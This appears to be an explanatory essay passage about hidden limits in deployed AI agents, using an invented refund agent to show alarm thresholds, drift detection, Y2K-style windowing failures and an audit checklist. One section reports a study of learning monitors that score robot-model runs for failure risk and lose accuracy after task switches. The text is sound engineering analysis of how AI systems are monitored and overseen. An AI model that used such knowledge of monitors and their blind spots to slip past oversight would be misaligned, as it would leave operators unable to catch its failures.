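Suppose the team behind the invented refund agent needs 4 months to test longer runs and fix whatever goes wrong. Run length doubles every 3.6 months and the team has tested it up to 8 hours, so A = 8 / 2.16, or about 3.7 hours. Runs now last 2 hours and will reach that level in about 3.2 months. If the team waited until runs lasted 6 hours, it would have only about six weeks before they reached the 8-hour limit, even though a quarter of the tested range would remain.

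If the quantity grows at a steady rate r, the alarm level is L − rR, where L is the limit and R is the time needed for the repair. HPE's storage drives log 24 hours of operation a day, so an operator who needs 60 days to replace them should start at 32,768 − 24 × 60 = 31,328 hours.

With a repair time of 4 months for every row, the refund agent's alarms are:

| Drifting quantity | Now | Limit or stand-in | Alarm level | Time until the alarm |
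|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human approvals | 50 an hour | 100 an hour | 63 an hour | 2 months |
| Run length | 2 hours | 8 hours | 3.7 hours | 3.2 months |
| Conversation length | 30 messages | 120 messages | 95 messages | 20 months |
| Largest refund | $800 | $1,000 | $984 | About 4.2 years |

Two of these need adjusting. Delays in the approval queue rise steeply above 90 requests an hour, so the support manager should use 90 as the limit. That lowers the alarm level to 57 an hour, which the queue will reach in only about five weeks. The refund alarm would give no warning of a sudden jump, such as one caused by the $1,200 product, so for that row the team should watch the sales department's plans instead of past refunds.

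The alarm level also depends on how often the team measures run length and how accurately it knows the growth rate. If the team checks run length only once a month, the alarm could come a month late, so the team should plan for 5 months instead of 4, which lowers the level to 3.1 hours. If run length might also double every 3 months instead of every 3.6, the level falls to 2.5 hours, not far above today's run length of 2 hours.

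GAO set deadlines the same way in its August 1998 guide to Y2K contingency planning. If a backup plan took eight months to put in place, the agency had to start by 30 April 1999 to have it fully tested before the end of the year. GAO called this date a trigger and told agencies to write one down for each plan.

### What drift detectors can detect

Many teams also use statistical drift detectors, which compare two batches of data, such as the customer messages used in the last test and this week's messages. A detector calculates how likely a difference at least as large as the one observed would be if nothing had changed, and raises an alarm if that probability is below a chosen level, such as 1%.

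Detectors are attractive because they work without the right answers. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 papers and articles, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) note that these answers are often unavailable while a system is in use. Operators therefore treat changes in the data as a sign that accuracy may have changed.

A change in the data is an unreliable sign that a model is failing. In *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025) reviewed 94 studies and stress that some changes do no harm, while some failures cause no detectable change. They give the example of a website whose younger users suddenly seem to visit fewer pages. The detector raises the same alarm for three different causes. An advertising campaign may have temporarily attracted older shoppers, so the engineers can wait. A competitor's sale may have changed what younger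 users do, so the model needs retraining. Or someone may have changed a data format, and the users are behaving as before.

A detector can also miss the change that matters most. If the refund agent's company shortens its return period from 30 days to 14, customers may keep writing the same messages, but many of the right answers will change. Researchers call this concept drift. Customers' messages also don't show when a counter in the server has reached its limit.

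A detector can miss slow growth if it compares each week's batch with the one from the week before. Conversations that double in length every year grow by about 1.3% a week, so such a detector may never raise an alarm, even after several years. The older batch should come from the last test and stay the same until the next one.

False alarms are the other problem. If a team runs 20 detectors every day, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm per run, it will get about 73 false alarms a year. If two real problems also occur and the detectors catch both, only 2 of the 75 alarms will be worth acting on, and the staff may well have stopped reading alarms by the time a real one arrives. Leest and colleagues list this alert fatigue among the main difficulties that practitioners report.

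Larger batches can trigger more alarms over changes that barely matter. Suppose the share of messages in French rises from 10% to 10.5%. With 1,000 messages in each batch, this rise is well within chance. With 100,000, it is almost four times the typical random variation and would set off the alarm, although the agent's work has hardly changed. Whether anyone has to respond should depend on the size of the change and its likely effect.

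Engineers can sort alarms more easily when they know what else is happening. An engineer with a list of advertising campaigns and recent software changes could quickly choose among the three explanations for the missing page visits. Leest and colleagues found that engineers often write sensible rules, such as an alert when the share of premium accounts changes by more than 10%, but record the reasons only in chat messages or personal notes. A team that already has a register of drifting quantities can record both there.

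### Monitors that keep learning

Some monitors are trained models, so they also have limits that come from their training. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, November 2026) studies monitors for robot arms that follow written instructions. Such a monitor uses the internal activity of the robot's model to give each run a risk score, so people can step in before it fails. Developers usually train the monitor once and leave it unchanged.

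The researchers replayed 434 recorded robot runs by four models and measured how often a monitor scored a failing run higher than a successful run of the same task. Guessing would give 50%. An unchanged monitor averaged 62% on the task it was trained for, but about 54% after the robot switched to another task and another version of its model. Changing the alarm threshold can't repair this, because the scores often rank successful runs above failing ones.

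Their alternative updates the monitor's last layer after every run, using only whether the run succeeded. After a switch, it averaged 66%, compared with 61% for a monitor that the researchers reset at exactly the right moment, though they planned that comparison after seeing the main results. In the first ten runs after a switch, the learning monitor was no better than the unchanged one, but in runs 21 to 30 it scored 71%, while the unchanged one scored 51%.

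Learning made the monitor perform worse while conditions stayed the same. Before any switch, the learning monitor averaged 56%, compared with 62% for the unchanged monitor. In simulations, it beat the unchanged monitor on four of five sets of tests, by 2 to 5 percentage points. Jadhav and colleagues also tried a drift detector to decide when to retrain. On the set of tests they had used for design, the detector typically responded 17 runs late. On all six sets of simulated tests, this method did worse than leaving the monitor unchanged.

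The monitor's performance also depends on when its alarm threshold is adjusted. The researchers aimed for false alarms on 10% of successful runs and adjusted the threshold only after successes. False alarms stayed between 8% and 9% overall, but reached 19% to 37% when the lighting and the objects changed together. When the researchers instead adjusted the threshold after every run, the many correct alarms on failing runs pushed it up. In one set of tests, the monitor then caught only 29% of failures, compared with 94% when they adjusted the threshold only after successes.

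The study used recordings rather than live robots, and its real-robot tests covered sudden switches, not slow drift. It also assumed that after each run, someone correctly reports whether the robot succeeded. That is plausible for a robot that either picks up a cup or drops it, but customers who are refunded too much seldom report it. If the refund agent's monitor counted every case without a complaint as a success, it would learn to treat overpayments as safe.

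### Checking a random sample

A refund team therefore needs people to check some of the cases that look fine. Bajaj classified 36 public incidents involving automated systems and found that 53% raised no alarm. The sample is small and comes from one researcher, and public incidents are not typical of all failures, but many of them shared a simple gap. At Air Canada, for instance, nothing in the system compared the chatbot's answers with the airline's rules. The chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement fare after his trip, which the rules did not allow, and a tribunal held the airline liable.

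If 2% of refunds are wrong, a random sample of 150 has a 95% chance of containing at least one error. The refund agent's staff currently have enough spare time to check 150 cases in three hours. The sample must be random and include cases that the agent never sent to staff, because a sample of only the cases it marked as doubtful would miss the errors it did not recognise.

### Choosing a repair

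When an alarm goes off, the team can widen the limit, remove it, make the system stop safely when it reaches the limit, or postpone the problem.

Widening a limit works well when the new limit is far beyond anything the system will meet, as with 64-bit time, but it works badly against fast growth. If the refund team extends its tested run length from 8 hours to 16, it gains 3.6 months, but the next extension takes 4 months. To keep up, each extension would have to multiply the limit by at least 2.16.

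The team could instead cap run length by ending every run after 4 hours and starting a new one. No run would then reach 8 hours, however much work there was. The FAA's order to switch off the Boeing 787's power regularly worked the same way. But each new run would need an account of the previous one that preserves the staff's instructions, so the team would have to test the handover.

A safe stop is useful even after the team has widened the limit, because the team's estimate of growth may be wrong. The agent could stop at 8 hours, save its place and pass unfinished claims to staff. It should also alert someone, since Cloudflare's engineers learned of their obvious failure much sooner than they would have learned of a silent one. The team can test the stop quickly by setting it to 10 minutes in the test copy. The team should also count the claims that would go to staff, because repairing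 one limit in the register can use up the margin on another.

### Windowing and the failures of January 2020

Postponing the failure is often the quickest repair, and Y2K teams did it on a large scale. *A Comparison of Year 2000 Solutions* (Fisher, 1998) lists three basic ways to correct two-digit years: expanding them to four digits, encoding dates differently, and windowing.

A programmer who uses windowing chooses a cut-off, for example 20. The program reads 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. Nobody has to change the stored data, and the program works until the end of 2019. On 1 January 2020, it reads the current year as 1920.

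A sliding window avoids this by moving forward every year, but it can change the meaning of old records. Suppose a program's window covers the 80 years before the current year and the 19 years after it. In 2000 the program read 40 as 1940, but from 2021 it reads 40 as 2040, which gives a customer born in 1940 a birth year in the future.

Programs with different windows can also interpret the same date differently. If one has a cut-off of 20 and another a cut-off of 50, a loan that ends in the year "35" runs until 1935 in the first and 2035 in the second. The US regulator of credit unions warned them that programs repaired by different methods still had to work together (NCUA, 1998).

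People knew at the time that windowing only moved the Y2K failure to a later date. Dorobek (1999), in *Windowing could make Y2K linger*, reported that some US officials expected to replace the affected systems before the windows ran out. Don Arnold, of the contractor Wang Federal Systems, replied that people had once said the same about the year 2000. The Agriculture Department took a better approach by recording in its database of systems whether each one used windowing and which period the window covered.

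The best-documented failure of January 2020 was in Splunk, which companies use to collect and search their computer records. Splunk recognised dates by comparing them with patterns in a file called datetime.xml. According to Splunk's *Timestamp recognition of dates with two-digit years fails beginning January 1, 2020*, the file accepted two-digit years only up to 19. From the new year, unrepaired copies would keep running but give many records the wrong date. They might then delete records at the wrong time or leave them out of searches. Users could not correct the dates afterwards, so they had to repair the program and load the original data again.

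The same file contained a second limit. Its pattern for Unix time accepted ten-digit numbers only if they began with 10 to 15, so it would fail on 13 September 2020, when the count reached 1,600,000,000. A user, satyenshah (2019), warned about this in *Splunk Y2K-type bug arriving on September 13, 2020*, but later added that he had not noticed the January limit, which was nearer.

Splunk's repair moved both limits to later dates. The new patterns accept two-digit years beginning with 2, which works until the end of 2029, and Unix times beginning with 16, which worked only until 14 November 2023. The developers had left a reminder beside the old pattern to update it before 2017. *Devs and Time Clock Rollovers* (2019) reports that the repaired file has the same reminder with 2017 changed to 2023. Splunk also gave users a test to confirm the repair, but its latest date was 1 January 2021, so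 it did not check dates past either new limit.

Other software also contained copies of the file. swasserroth warned in *More year-2020 bugs (datetime.xml)* that some add-ons had their own version, so a company could update Splunk and still have the fault. Infoblox, another software company, had to warn its customers about the fault.

Other machines failed at the same time, but the evidence that windowing was the cause is weaker. Parking meters in New York stopped taking cards. CBS News' *Parking Meters Across NYC Not Accepting Credit Cards* reports the city's explanation that the software had an "established end date" of 1 January 2020, which the supplier, Flowbird, had never updated. Flowbird blamed an anti-fraud setting. Both could be true, since a security setting can have an end date, but neither statement mentions two-digit years. In *Is the Y2K bug alive after all?*, Ducklin doubted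 that this was a Y2K-style bug.

In Poland, Novitus cash registers did not change their date to 2020. Gut and Niemiec, in *Gigantyczna awaria kas fiskalnych w całej Polsce*, report that the manufacturer mentioned only a clock error. Slashdot's *This Year's Y2K20 Bug Came Directly From 'A Lazy Fix'* (2020) cites a *New Scientist* article that attributed several of the failures, including one in a wrestling game, to windowing. When planning a repair, the exact mechanism matters less than the fact that the meters had an end date that nobody moved in time.

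Postponement can still be sensible if the system really will be retired before the new limit arrives, or if the team needs time to build something better. The new limit then needs its own row in the register, with an owner and an alarm. If replacing Splunk's two-digit years takes two years, for example, work has to begin by the start of 2028. A reminder in a file is not enough, because nobody sees it without opening the file.

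### Plans for limits nobody found

Since no search finds everything, the team also needs a plan for unexpected failures. GAO's contingency guide told agencies to assume they would lose all their mission-critical systems, including those they had repaired. For each core task, they had to decide the minimum acceptable service and how soon to restore normal service. They then had to choose a fallback, name the people who would run it and rehearse it with them. GAO also suggested shutting systems down on 31 December 1999 and switching them back on in stages the next day.

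Suppose the refund agent receives 300 claims an hour and sends 50 of them to staff (all the figures are invented). Staff can handle only 100 claims an hour, so they couldn't take over completely if the company had to switch the agent off. A realistic minimum fallback might be to handle the 100 most urgent claims each hour and tell the other customers to expect a delay.

After five hours, 1,000 claims will be waiting. The agent might work through them quickly once it is back, but at its usual referral rate it would send 167 of them to staff, who can take only 50 extra cases an hour. Those cases would keep staff at full capacity for more than three hours, so the company should release the backlog gradually.

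The plan also has to cover damage discovered late. For every payment, the system should keep the original messages, the model version, the instructions in force and how long the agent had been running. If staff later learn that the agent makes mistakes after its tenth hour, they can then find the affected refunds. Splunk users could correct their wrong dates only if they had kept the original data and could load it again.

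Rehearsing for an hour with the agent switched off would show whether staff can still open the order system, find the refund rules and make payments by themselves. These skills fade as the agent takes over more of the work. The register could also include a row for the number of staff who have settled a claim unaided in the past three months.

### Declaring the tested range

A team that knows its tested ranges can pass them on, as the Ariane 5 board wanted developers to do. The refund agent's statement might be a single sentence: English only, conversations up to 120 messages, runs up to 8 hours and refunds up to $1,000, each tested separately in December 2026 with the current model and scaffold. The word "separately" matters because the next team can tell from it that nobody has tried a 120-message conversation in the eighth hour of a run.

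The statement should also give the accuracy at the top of each range and describe what happens beyond it. If a program can read the statement, the scaffold could compare each conversation with the declared range and send the 121st message to staff, or at least record that the system has left its tested range.

AI companies already publish system cards, documents that describe a model's abilities, its safety tests and the risks its developers found. They are valuable, but they mainly cover how the model did in chosen tests. An operator who wants to know whether the results hold for a 10-hour run on refund claims will usually have to test that.

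Engineers define a self-driving car's *operational design domain* as the conditions in which its automated driving is designed to work, such as certain roads, speeds, weather and times of day. California's rules for driverless cars require a manufacturer to state this domain and certify that the car cannot drive itself outside it, so a car that reaches the limit of its domain should stop safely.

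The comparison is limited because a car can determine where it is and often whether it is raining. A scaffold can count messages and hours, but it can't easily detect that a customer's problem is unlike anything in the tests. During the San Francisco blackout, requests from Waymo's whole fleet overloaded its staff. Conditions declared for only one unit can miss this kind of failure, so the refund agent's declared range should include how many copies may run at once.

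### Protecting and requiring disclosure

A supplier may not want to publish its limits, because customers' lawyers could use the statement against it. Companies had the same worry about Y2K. The US Congress responded with the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act, which became law in October 1998.

Under the Act, a company was generally liable for an inaccurate statement about Y2K only if the other side proved that the company knew the statement was wrong, meant to deceive or was reckless about its accuracy. If the company formally labelled a statement as a readiness disclosure, opponents generally could not use it in court to prove that its contents were true. The Act also gave competitors a limited exemption from antitrust law so that they could exchange information about faults and repairs.

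The Act did not require disclosure or excuse the failures themselves, and its protection excluded many statements companies made when selling to consumers. A similar law for tested ranges would let a supplier admit that it had never tested runs longer than 8 hours without giving future litigants evidence against it. This would encourage honest suppliers to share what they know, but it would give careless ones no reason to run more tests.

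The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its most detailed duties for high-risk systems, such as those that companies use to select job applicants. Providers must follow a written plan to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, and they must report serious incidents. Their instructions must state the system's expected accuracy and any known circumstances that could affect it. Companies that use the system must monitor it according to those instructions.

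The high-risk monitoring duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Parliament and the member states backed later dates of 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that have their own safety laws. On that timetable, the duties do not yet apply in December 2026.

Suppliers of general-purpose models, including large language models, have had duties since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. For models already on the market when the duties began, suppliers have until August 2027 to comply. Suppliers must tell companies that build on their models what the models' capabilities and limitations are, including the maximum input size. Suppliers of the most powerful models must also assess major risks and report serious incidents.

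An operator can receive everything on the Act's list and still not know the input length at which accuracy starts to fall. A refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, so most of the monitoring described here would be voluntary.

### When many users share a limit

NYC DOT's *DOT Issues Update on Credit Card Payment Outage at Municipal Parking Meters* (2020) reports that dozens of American cities with the same parking meter software as New York had the same problem, including Washington, Austin and Las Vegas. By 3 January, crews working around the clock had repaired about 1,750 of New York's roughly 14,000 meters, and the city expected the rest to take almost another week. Novitus could not repair its cash registers remotely. One Kraków pharmacist told Gut and Niemiec that a technician had to collect each register, take it to a service centre and bring it back.

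A shared limit makes failures happen together, even if the average number stays the same. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of a failure in any month. If the failures are independent, about 10 companies will need help each month, and the supplier can plan for that. If all the companies depend on one hidden limit, nothing may happen for years, and then all 1,000 will need help on the same day.

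Many companies now rent the same few language models. Limits on conversation length or refund size will affect some of these companies years before others, because each has its own longest conversation and largest refund. A limit that depends on the date would affect them all at once, as would a faulty update to the model they share. Systems that use different models can also share a limit if they use the same scaffold or the same library for running models.

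Companies that reach a limit early can warn the rest, as bond traders in the 1970s could have warned everyone about the year 2000 problem. The warning reaches the others only if the first company recognises the cause and tells the supplier, and the supplier tells its other customers. The supplier is best placed to give the warning, since it can compare the longest inputs it receives with the longest it has tested and contact customers whose inputs are approaching that length.

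A second supplier is a reasonable fallback, but only if the refund team has run its 200 test cases on that supplier's model. Other companies may have the same plan. If the first supplier fails, they will all switch at about the same time, and the second may not have enough capacity for them. The contract should specify how much capacity the second supplier reserves for the team, and the team's plan should still include a minimum service that needs no model.

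### When the audit is done

An audit can't prove that no hidden limits remain, but the team can estimate how many it missed. Someone outside the team first adds five artificial limits to the test copy, such as a cap on the number of items in an order. Suppose the team finds four of these and 12 real ones. If the real limits are equally easy to find, there are about 12 / 0.8 = 15 of them, and about three are still hidden. The true number is probably higher, because real limits tend to be harder to find than artificial ones.

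The team can call the audit done when it has evidence for each of these:

1. Every row of the register has an owner, a peak value, a growth rate from the system's own logs and a highest tested value, or a note that nobody knows it.
2. Someone outside the team has read the list of drifting quantities and looked for missing ones.
3. Engineers have traced what feeds each important fixed limit, and tested just below it, at it and just above it.
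4. For each learned limit, tests extend beyond the value expected by the next audit plus the time a repair would take.
5. The complete system has passed a forward test with all the quantities at their projected values together.
6. Each alarm level follows from the growth rate and the repair time. Someone has set off every alarm on purpose, and the right person responded.
7. People regularly check a random sample of outcomes, including cases that raised no alarm.
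8. The team has pushed a test copy past each known limit and recorded whether it stops, warns someone or carries on with wrong output.
9. Every limit that the team has postponed is back in the register with its new date.
10. Staff have worked through a rehearsal with the AI switched off.
11. The tested ranges are attached to this version of the model and scaffold, where other teams will find them.
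12. The next audit has a date, and the team has agreed which events would bring it forward, such as a new model, a new product or a second department that wants to use the agent.
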